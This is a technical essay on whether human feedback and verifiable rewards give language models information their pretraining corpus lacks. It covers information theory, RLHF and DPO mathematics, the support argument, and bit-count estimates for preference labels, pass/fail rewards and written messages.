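# Whether human feedback and joint problem solving give AI systems information their training data lacks

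## What it means for feedback to add new information

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. The result is the base model. All later training is called post-training, and it uses example answers, people's ratings and rewards from automatic checks.

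Human feedback enters during post-training. The model answers a request, a person reacts to the answer, the developer uses the reaction to change the weights, and people then react to the changed model. According to Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, most of the human data used today comes from expert annotators who rank or write answers outside real conversations. They and others want to use ordinary users' replies instead.

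Researchers disagree about whether human feedback gives a model information that its training corpus lacked or only changes how likely the model is to produce things it could already produce. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part arises because people use "new" in at least three senses.

### What a person can convey

Suppose a user asks a model for a script that deploys a data-processing program to the company's staging server, the machine on which a team tries out software before release. The model writes one. The script handles its tables with numpy, a Python library for numerical arrays, and connects to the server through port 8080. It fails. The user might reply in any of these ways:

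(a) "that's wrong"

(b) "use pandas, not numpy" (pandas is a Python library made for tables)

(c) "our staging server has refused port 8080 since Tuesday"

Reply (a) is a judgment of one particular output and can't be understood without the script. Reply (b) conveys what the user wants. Reply (c) is a fact about the world, true regardless of the script or the user's preferences. Real messages mix these types. A user who sends (c) also implies that the script is wrong, and (b) may be an implicit judgment of the script if numpy was the wrong tool for the job.

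Users volunteer all of this. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations between people and chat models and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. The user rephrased the request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, said what was wrong or how to fix it in 18, and expressed approval in 9. Only 13 were bare verdicts like (a). Annotators, however, mostly supply something close to a bare verdict, since a preference label records only which of two or more outputs a person judged better.

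### Three senses of "new"

A contribution is *new to the corpus* when the pretraining corpus neither states it nor contains enough to derive it. It is *new to the model* when the model would not have produced or predicted it without being told, even if the corpus contains it. It is *retained* when it still affects the model's behaviour in later conversations that don't include the original message. A contribution can have any of these properties without the others.

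The port is the clearest example of new information. The server began refusing connections on Tuesday, months after the corpus was compiled, and nobody outside the company wrote about it. Reply (c) is therefore new to the corpus and to the model, which could at best have guessed it.

Reply (b) depends on why the user sent it. If numpy was a mistake, the reply is not new to the corpus, where thousands of pages describe pandas as the usual library for tables. It may still be new to the model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such corrections help. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, had another model plant one error in each, and asked two models to improve the damaged answers with and without a simulated user's correction. One type of error replaced a name with a related wrong one,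 and their example is numpy in place of pandas. The correction was mostly redundant for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which repaired 85.1% of these errors without feedback and 94.8% with it. It was new about half the time to the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which repaired 47.4% without feedback and 83.1% with it.

But perhaps numpy would have worked fine and the user's team just happens to standardise on pandas. Then (b) gives a fact about that team, which no corpus could be expected to contain. Such personal feedback is common. When the same researchers moved from planted errors to real conversations, they used a model to pick out the feedback that should apply to every user who asks the same question. Only 47.9% qualified, and they discarded the rest (their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan). That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed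 much of the feedback most likely to be new to the corpus.

Reply (a) is the hardest to classify. No document in the corpus contains a verdict on a script that did not exist a minute ago. The verdict may still be derivable from the rules of Python if the script has an ordinary bug, but not if it fails because of the port. To a model, even a bare "that's wrong" can be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback that stated only that a problem existed, and it raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate over all four types of error from 86.3% to 89.7%. It helped the weaker Qwen3-8B more, raising its rate from 49.2% to 59.5%. All these errors were in answers that a model had presumably got right at first, so the experiment gives evidence about what is new to a given model but hardly any about what is new to the corpus.

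It also provides no evidence about retention, because nobody trained a model on the corrections. By default, the model retains none of the three replies. It reads each one as part of the conversation, and its weights don't change. For a reply to last, someone has to train a model on it or store it where later conversations can reach it. New information isn't always worth keeping this way. The port fact is the newest of the three but probably the worst candidate for training, since it concerns one company and stops being true when an administrator reopens the port.

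### Measuring information in bits

The amount of information in feedback can be measured in bits. Learning that an event with probability P happened provides log₂(1/P) bits, so the result of a fair coin flip provides one bit. Suppose a model has written code using numpy and assigns a 90% probability to the user being content with that and 10% to the user wanting pandas. The reply "use pandas, not numpy" then provides log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, while a reply that numpy was fine, which the model expected, would provide only about 0.15 bits.

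*Entropy* is the average of this quantity over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits. It measures how uncertain the model is before the reply arrives, and it is also the minimum average number of bits needed to encode the reply.

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy of the target Y minus the entropy that remains once the message X is known, or I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Suppose exactly one of the script's eight lines is at fault, each equally likely, so the entropy is log₂(8) = 3 bits. If users always named the faulty line, the mutual information between reply and line would be 3 bits. If they named only the half of the script containing it, it would be 1 bit. If they only ever wrote "that's wrong", it would be zero, because everyone already knew that. Information is always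 about some target, and arguments over whether feedback is informative often become confused because the two sides have different targets in mind.

*KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose training on the reply raises the model's probability for pandas from 10% to 50%. The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9), or about 0.74 bits. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the new model's choices with a code designed for the old one. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the divergence of the old model from the new is about 0.53 bits. If the old model had given pandas a probability of zero, the divergence of the new model from the old would be infinite.

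KL divergence also gives a rough measure of how much a model retains from training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) estimates how much information a training run moves into a model's weights by adding up the divergence between a teacher model and the student model learning from it at each step. A cruder estimate needs only the loss curve. It adds up the number of bits by which the finished model predicts each training example better than the model did when that example first appeared in training. Both estimates are totals for a whole run, so neither can show whether the model retained one user's remark.

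### The data processing inequality

The main theoretical argument that people matter rests on a theorem from the same body of mathematics. Let W be something one would like to know, X the corpus, and Y anything produced from the corpus by any procedure, random steps included. The data processing inequality states that

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

Processing X into Y can preserve the information X contains about W or lose some of it, but can never add to it, because Y depends only on X and on randomness unrelated to W. Anyone who has X could therefore have produced Y themselves.

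Y includes the base model, every answer sampled from it, its criticisms of those answers, any synthetic textbook it writes, and a second model trained on that textbook. Let W be whether the staging server accepts port 8080 today. The corpus can give at best a base rate for how often servers refuse ports, and no amount of sampling or self-criticism will improve on that.

A person is a separate source, with a line to W that doesn't run through the corpus. Write F for the person's feedback. Then

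I(W; X and F together) = I(W;X) + I(W;F|X),

where the last term is what the feedback reveals about W to someone who already has the corpus. That term is a fair formal version of "new to the corpus". It can be zero, if all the person does is repeat what the corpus already yields, so the theorem shows that people *can* contribute what processing cannot, and leaves open whether they do in a given case. Nor are people the only outside source. A model with network access could try the port itself.

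The same reasoning applies within post-training. Developers often use human preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, and then use its scores in place of further human labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and that sampling new answers for it to score creates no "*bona fide* human preferences".

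### What follows from the corpus and is still out of reach

Training can improve a model without adding human information, although the inequality alone would make a lot of such training look pointless. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares two models trained from the same starting point for the same number of steps. The first learned directly from a fixed set of preference labels. The second learned from its own new answers, ranked by a reward model trained only on those labels, so it received no additional human information. At the paper's smaller model size, GPT-4o preferred the first model's summaries to human-written ones in 49.7% of cases, and the second model's in 56.1%.

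The inequality ignores how much computation it takes to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are noise to a reader without that power. The paper redefines entropy as the best average prediction that a specified family of predictors can achieve, and information as the improvement in prediction when those predictors are given the message. If the family includes every conceivable predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a realistic family, decrypting the messages raises their information about the plans from nearly nothing to a lot.

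Finzi and colleagues develop the idea for machine learning. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises its length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure a learner can extract within the time limit. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random within that limit. Their best-known motivating example is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules and self-play, with no human games. The rules and the learning algorithm fit in a short description, so the finished player contains almost no information by the classical measures, which makes those measures unhelpful for describing it.

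They also ran a small experiment with cellular automata. A row of 64 cells, each on or off, updates 48 times by a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits identify one, and the rule and the first row together determine the last row. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once. They improved slowly on rule 54, and kept improving with more compute, but made no progress on rule 30. A person who told such a model the last row under rule 30 would convey zero bits by Shannon's measure, but up to 64 bits relative to the model's own predictions.

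Whether any of this violates the data processing inequality is a matter of wording. Xu and colleagues write that their kind of information violates it. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but holds that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The second wording seems better, because the theorem still holds, but we cannot infer from it what a learner with limited computing power can do.

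The definition of "new to the corpus" counts anything derivable from the corpus as old. If the corpus contains the axioms of some branch of mathematics, then every proof from those axioms is derivable from it, including proofs nobody has found yet. A mathematician who gives a model such a proof has added nothing new by this definition, but may have saved the model more computation than anyone could carry out. So the objection that feedback contains nothing new to the corpus is weaker than it sounds.

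### Why reweighting and new information are compatible

*Reweighting* means changing the probabilities of outputs the model could already produce. The best reason to think that post-training does little else is how small a change it takes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the information a model holds about a task as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest program that does it with the model's weights to hand. For some of their tasks, which covered school mathematics, translation and instruction following, they found that a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to bring a pretrained model to strong performance. If so little has to be added, nearly all of the ability must have been there beforehand.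 (The superficial alignment hypothesis of the title is the claim that models learn almost all they know in pretraining.)

The best argument that feedback does add new information is that much of what users say concerns things no training corpus could contain: what this person is trying to do, what they disliked about the last answer, what changed this week. Such messages are common. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and 26.5% of them were renewed attempts at a request that included some feedback on the previous answer. After a conversation's fifth turn, the share was 83%. These message counts don't measure how much information the messages carried or how much of it the model could have predicted.

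Both reasons are sound, and they are compatible. The 151-kilobyte figure is for tasks that the corpus covers abundantly, and it still amounts to about 1.2 million bits, or the answers to 1.2 million well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Feedback can also reweight the model's probabilities and add new information at the same time, because the information that determines the reweighting can come from outside the corpus. Suppose the model writes eight versions of the deployment script, one for each port the server might accept. It can already write every version, so moving all the probability onto the one that works is only reweighting, but doing so takes 3 bits about the server that the corpus does not contain.

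*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works this out in a setting simple enough for proofs. A model estimates the coefficients of a linear relationship from a little real data, then generates artificial data points from its estimate. A verifier, human or machine, accepts each point that lies close enough to what its own beliefs predict and rejects the rest. The model retrains on the accepted points and repeats the process. The verifier never reveals its beliefs and gives only a yes or no, at most one bit per point. Although the model generates every retraining example itself, under suitable conditions its estimate improves and, over many rounds, converges on the verifier's beliefs. Information about those beliefs can only have reached the model through the yeses and noes. The same pattern appeared with images. A generator was trained on 500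 handwritten digits and then retrained for 40 rounds on its own output. Its drawings deteriorated badly without the filter, but with it they became visually comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 digits.

However, this procedure converges to the verifier's beliefs, even where they differ from the truth. In those cases, the early gains level off and can reverse. Outside information can be wrong, and the procedure absorbs errors as readily as correct information.

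Selection is also limited to what the model offers. With eight plausible ports, a handful of samples will include the right one. But suppose the script also needs a randomly generated 128-bit access key. A language model gives every string of characters some probability above zero, so the key is technically within its support, the set of outputs it might produce. In practice, the model would have to guess among 2¹²⁸ keys, and no feasible number of rejections would lead it to the right one, so the user has to type it in.

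## How preference training reweights a model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training on human judgments, also works by selection. People compare answers that a model has written, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

### From comparisons to changed weights

Before applying RLHF, developers usually train the base model on example answers that people have written, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 100,000 comparisons, and then 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

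Developers collect the comparisons by sampling two or more answers to the same prompt and asking a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it's worth checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. That choice may well convey a fact about the world, but the label doesn't record whether the person cared about the name, the caution or the fuller reply, and a model trained on it could learn to favor any of these.

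People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to the labels. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first response scores 1 point higher, and to 95% if it scores 3 points higher. The reward model that produces these scores is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made.

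The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, which they don't. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two prominent RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

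In the last step, the language model (called the *policy* in reinforcement learning) writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would be optimal even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

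### What training aims at

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y and p(y) the policy's. Training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, computed with natural logarithms, and β is the weight of the penalty on that divergence.

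The best policy has a simple form. Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The quantities p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and substituting it in gives

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J has exactly one maximum, at p = p*, where the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), with r the answer's reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' theorem, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and p* as the posterior.

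Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | e^(r/β) | Old probability × e^(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 403 | 4.03 | 0.72 |

The fifth column adds up to Z, about 5.6, and dividing by Z gives the last column. C's probability rises from one in a hundred to almost three in four. B's probability hardly changes despite its positive reward, because its factor of 7.4 is only slightly above the average factor, Z. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 4.1 bits, and average reward rises from 0.12 to 2.28. A policy that always answered C would get an average reward of 3, but its penalty would be larger, and J would be 0.70 instead of 0.86.

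### Reaching the same target without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually abbreviated to DPO. Solving the formula for p* for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln[p*(y)/p₀(y)] + β ln Z.

The awkward term is Z, a sum over every possible answer that nobody can compute for a real model. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 therefore depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered each of them:

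P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β ln[p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)] − β ln[p(y₂)/p₀(y₂)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). In the example, C's probability has grown by a factor of 72 and A's has shrunk by a factor of 5.6. The logarithms of these changes differ by 6, and β times 6 is 3, exactly the gap between the two rewards.

DPO adjusts the policy directly until this formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It reaches the same p* as RLHF if optimisation is exact, the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the model is flexible enough to represent p*. Lambert's rule of thumb is that in practice DPO gets about 80% or more of RLHF's final performance at far lower cost.

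### The answer nobody samples

Suppose another answer, D, has the same reward as C, 3, but an old probability of one in a billion. The formula multiplies D's probability by 72, the same factor as for C, so its ideal new probability is about 7 in 100 million.

Even that is optimistic, because training has to use samples to approach the goal the formula describes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the difficulty by *response coverage*, the average number of samples a model needs to produce a best possible answer. If D were the only good answer, that number would be a billion. A run that samples a thousand answers to this prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing D. In practice, then, the policy never writes D, so the reward model never scores it and no update rewards it. Huang and colleagues note that if rewards are either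 0 or 1, the estimated update from a batch with no correct answer is zero. *MInTRL* (2026) reports more generally that when samples are limited, training on a model's own outputs behaves as though there were no rewards outside the visible part of the model's distribution.

### The support argument

This is the basis of a well-known argument that RLHF cannot add abilities. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, state it as a corollary. With its steps written out, it runs:

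1. A model has the capacity to answer a question correctly if it gives the correct answer a probability other than zero.
2. Preference training aims at the reference model's distribution, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.
3. Zero times any finite number is zero, so this target gives zero probability to every answer that had zero probability before.
4. The best that training can do is to reach the target.
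5. Therefore RLHF cannot give a model the capacity to answer a question if the base model lacked it.

Lv and colleagues offer this as the explanation for experiments in which repeated sampling from base models could already produce most of the reasoning the models showed after reinforcement learning.

The argument is valid, but it proves almost nothing when capacity is defined this way. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each possible next piece of text and divides by the total. Exponentials are never zero, so (rounding aside) every answer of finite length has some positive probability. By this definition, even a network with random weights has the capacity to answer every question correctly, and there are no zero probabilities for training to preserve. Taking support away is easier. Korbak and colleagues describe a constraint that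 sets the probability of any text containing a curse to exactly zero, and no finite reward could then make that probability positive again.

The third step fails if we repair the argument by replacing "zero" with "too rare to turn up in practice", though that change does give capacity a useful meaning. Multiplying a small probability by a large enough weight can make a rare answer common, while an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A sample of ten answers from the old model would miss C about 90% of the time, yet C is the usual answer after training. Even D would become as probable as the other three together if its reward were about 11.2 instead of 3, so what keeps it out of reach is the difficulty of finding it.

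The source of the samples therefore matters, and they don't all come from the reference model. The policy's typical outputs change as it trains. Suppose D consists of three unusual moves, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and the reward model gives partial credit for each. Training on answers that contain the first move might bring that move up to half of all answers, which would make D appear once in two million samples. If the same happened with the second move, D would appear once in four thousand samples, which an ordinary run can find. But if only the complete D earns credit, this process never starts.

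Developers can also reset the reference model to the latest policy and begin another round. If each round is solved exactly, it multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, and C's probability in the example reaches 99.6% after two rounds. So the model doesn't have to stay close to the original permanently. But D has the same reward as C, so it would remain ten million times rarer than C after any number of rounds.

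Huang and colleagues show that training may also fail to reach its target. They construct a case in which the starting model produces a best answer at least once in six samples on average, yet basic policy-gradient training drives that answer's probability to almost nothing while average reward keeps rising. Recovering then takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the necessary improvement also allows the collapse. Combining a strong penalty with frequent resets does prevent it. For simplified models whose internal features stay fixed, they prove that several popular algorithms, modified in this way, find near-optimal policies, and that how much training this takes depends on how often the starting model produced good answers. The constructed case shows that preference training can lose good answers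 the model already had, but it is artificial, and how often this happens in real training is an open question.

Nor do the compared answers have to come from the model in training. The two answers about South Africa's president came from two different models. A person could put D into a comparison by hand, and DPO would raise its probability relative to the rejected answer however unlikely the model was to write it. If D won every such comparison, DPO's loss would keep falling as D's odds grew, with no finite stopping point. *MInTRL* analyses a milder form of outside help, in which a few corrections redirect an answer that the model is otherwise writing itself. It shows that N corrections can expose answers up to (1/ν)^N times less likely, where ν is an assumed lower limit on how reachable each corrected piece of text is. With ν at one in a thousand, three corrections would cover a factor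 of a billion. (Example answers written by people, from the stage before RLHF, can introduce rare answers too. The reference model in the formula is usually not the base model that the conclusion is about.)

The account so far treats answers as separate entries in a list. In a neural network they share weights, so an update that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of countless others that nobody rated, including answers to other prompts. D might become more likely because it resembles C, even if the policy has never written D. The side effects can also be bad. Lv and colleagues cite studies in which DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers and thereby made models more prone to answers unlike either of the ones compared. Although p* in principle specifies a probability for every answer, training has samples and scores for very few of them, and the probabilities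 of the rest depend on how the network generalises.

Finally, the argument is about which answers are possible and leaves open where the information that selects among them comes from. As with the eight versions of the deployment script, that information can come from outside the corpus even if the model could already write every answer. In RLHF the reward selects among the answers, and people shape the reward. Korbak and colleagues note, for example, that developers decide which data to include, how to word the guidelines, whom to hire and how much to pay. Most of the RLHF studies they looked at had recruited crowdworkers only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. Other annotators could have produced different scores and, from the same base model, a different assistant. Whatever in the scores is specific to the annotators is information that the base model's probabilities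 did not supply. The case is less clear when AI models do the labelling, and Lambert says they now provide much of the feedback in RLHF.

### Why the detour through a reward model helps

By the data processing inequality, neither a reward model nor fresh samples can add information about people's preferences beyond what the labels contain, so training directly on the labels should do at least as well as fitting a reward model first. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and direct training on the labels have the same optimal policies if reward models and policies can express the same set of scoring rules and optimisation is exact.

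Yet in the summarisation experiment described earlier, the models trained through a reward model did better. All the models came from the small open Pythia family and were trained with DPO under identical settings. One group trained on the human labels, and the other on pairs that the reward model had picked as the best and worst of 25 summaries per post. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also found a gap at the next model size up, where GPT-4o preferred the first group's summaries to human-written ones 54.9% of the time and the second group's 60.8% of the time. A second round of DPO on the human labels raised the smaller model's score by only 2.5 points, while a round of reward-model training after DPO raised it by 9.6.

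The paper goes through six explanations. Four of them fared badly:

- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But the reward model makes up their labels from the old data, and in theory one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling at all.
- Reward-model training might do a better job of keeping the policy near the reference model. Both groups had the same penalty, though, and the gap was still there. This could be part of the story but not all of it.
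- Redundant samples might make the computation easier, in the way that extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. Nearly tripling the number of prompts should then have helped, and it raised the scores by only about half a point.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. So the experimenters built a deliberately narrow dataset, in which every answer came from one model and GPT-4o chose the winners. The gap remained: DPO reached 56.8%, and an added round of reward-model training took it to 65.2%.

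The evidence is consistent with a fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Ordinary reward models predicted unseen choices better than DPO models used as reward models, and were better at picking the best of many summaries. But this doesn't explain much, because both started from the same weights and learned from the same labels, so the difference in generalisation itself needs explaining.

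The best-supported explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the same labels may be enough to train a good judge (the reward model) but not to train a good writer (the policy) directly. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the writers that some simple judge would rate best, a much smaller set. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

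This explanation predicts that the gap should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing. One test used two-word summaries, and the extra round of reward-model training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden human-written summary. Judging well on that measure requires the hidden summary, and a model that had it could easily write it out. The extra round did not improve the score (0.354 before, 0.352 after).

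Getting two such predictions right is decent evidence, though it comes from one type of task and fairly small models. Another possible explanation for the two-word result is that the 25 samples gave the reward model little to choose from, since there are far fewer different two-word summaries than full-length ones.

If the explanation is right, the additional gain from reinforcement learning here came from making better use of human information already in the labels. For the same reason, the paper recommends that developers use scarce human labels to train judges when judging is easier than writing.

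## How much information feedback carries, and how much adaptation needs

Human labels are scarce, and each one carries little information. That matters less if a pretrained model needs only a little information to become useful. Researchers have estimated both amounts in bits, and the estimates are relevant to whether feedback can add anything new.

### Preference labels

A preference label records a choice between two answers, so it can carry at most one bit, and in practice it carries less because raters disagree. Suppose that for each pair of answers there is a preference most people share, that a rater reports it with probability a, and that raters err independently of one another. Two raters agree when both report the shared preference or both get it wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 73% of the time, an assumed figure close to the 68% and 72% that Korbak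 and colleagues cite for two real projects, a is about 84%. The rater's errors then account for 0.64 bits of uncertainty, which leaves 0.36 bits of information per label about the shared preference. At 68% agreement, a is 80% and a label carries 0.28 bits.

At 0.36 bits each, a million labels carry about 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes. The roughly 100,000 comparisons that OpenAI used for InstructGPT would carry about 4.5 kilobytes, around the size of a two-page letter saved as plain text. Both totals are upper limits because they assume that no label helps predict another. If a reward model already assigns a 90% probability to people preferring one of the two answers, the next rater's label adds only 0.14 bits.

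Some comparisons carry more information than others. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a comparison reveals about the parameters of a Bradley-Terry reward model. The amount is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a person prefers the first answer, so a pair that splits raters evenly reveals about five times as much as an otherwise similar pair that splits them 95 to 5. This is why researchers have designed methods for choosing which pairs to show, and to which raters. But an unpredictable label is only informative if the developer is unsure how the two answers compare. If a developer can't tell whether the first answer leads by 3 points or trails by 3, a label gives about 0.7 bits of information about which is true. If the developer already knows that the answers are equally good, the label is just as unpredictable but gives no information.

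The 0.36 figure also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Raters who all like long answers will agree more often while revealing less about quality. Raters who disagree because they want different things aren't making errors, but the calculation treats their differences as noise. A developer who wanted to serve each of them separately would consider those differences the most valuable part of the data.

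### Pass/fail rewards

For some tasks an automatic check can replace the rater. A program can run unit tests on code or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and the resulting score is called a verifiable reward. If the score is simply pass or fail, it also carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time does it carry that much. At a success rate of 1% it carries 0.08 bits on average, because the result is almost always a failure, which was already expected.

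In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel compares a verdict on the model's own attempt with showing it the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, seeing that answer provides log₂(1/p) bits, while the verdict provides the entropy of an event with probability p.

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass/fail verdict | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
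|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

Seeing the correct answer tells a model at least as much as a pass-or-fail verdict, because anyone who sees the answer can work out whether their own attempt passed. Patel's formulas seem to favour the verdict when the model's chance of passing is above 50%. At 90%, they give the verdict 0.47 bits and the answer 0.15. But the 0.47 is an average over passing and failing, while the 0.15 applies only to the unsurprising case where the model's most likely answer is correct.

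This objection doesn't undermine Patel's main point, which is about the bottom of the table. He assumes, following the scaling laws for pretraining, that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a model that learned only from verdicts would spend most of its training at success rates where a verdict carries almost no information. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often, and Patel thinks this explains why it seems only to bring out abilities the pretrained model already had. He also suggests ways to keep the success rate near 50%, such as giving the model harder problems as it improves or having it play against an opponent of similar strength.

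One might still hope to get more out of an attempt than its verdict, since a model can write thousands of words before the check. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, show why the usual algorithms can't. In a policy-gradient method, the family that includes PPO, each attempt changes the weights by

G = S × A.

S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the text just written more probable. A is the *advantage*, a single number for how much better the attempt scored than expected. Given the training history, S depends only on the model and its own text, and neither reveals anything further about the reward function R. Only A does. By the data processing inequality, the update can't contain more information about R than A does:

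I(G;R) ≤ H(A).

If A can take B different values, H(A) is at most log₂(B), however long the attempt and however large the model.

Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with verifiable rewards, made 5.3 million attempts, which would supply 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

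They therefore expected reinforcement learning to need very little storage, and tested this with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The smallest standard version for this model adds 3 million weights, and it matched the accuracy of training all eight billion. The result fits the argument but tests it only loosely, because 3 million weights can store far more than 320,000 bits.

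Schulman and his colleagues point out that the bound has a limited scope. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings, such as a server's reply to a request, could take in much more information per attempt.

### Written messages

A written reply has no such limit. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn from each token (a word or word fragment). Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but once a model has learned which words usually follow which, the next token provides only about 3 bits.

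At 3 bits a token, "our staging server has refused port 8080 since Tuesday" carries about 30 bits, as much as 80 preference labels at 0.36 bits each. If the model thought there was a 5% chance that the port was closed, learning that it is closed provides 4.3 of those bits, and the day of the week provides another 2.8. The remaining 23 or so encode wording, such as the choice of "refused" over "blocked", which doesn't help anyone fix the script. The 128-bit access key also fits on one line, but every bit of it is necessary, and conveying it would take more than 350 preference labels.

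Whether information is useful depends on the learner. Patel gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The next word is hard to predict, but a model in pretraining learns nothing general from it, because the answer depends on which Bob the text is about. The same word might be worth remembering for an assistant that works for one particular Bob.

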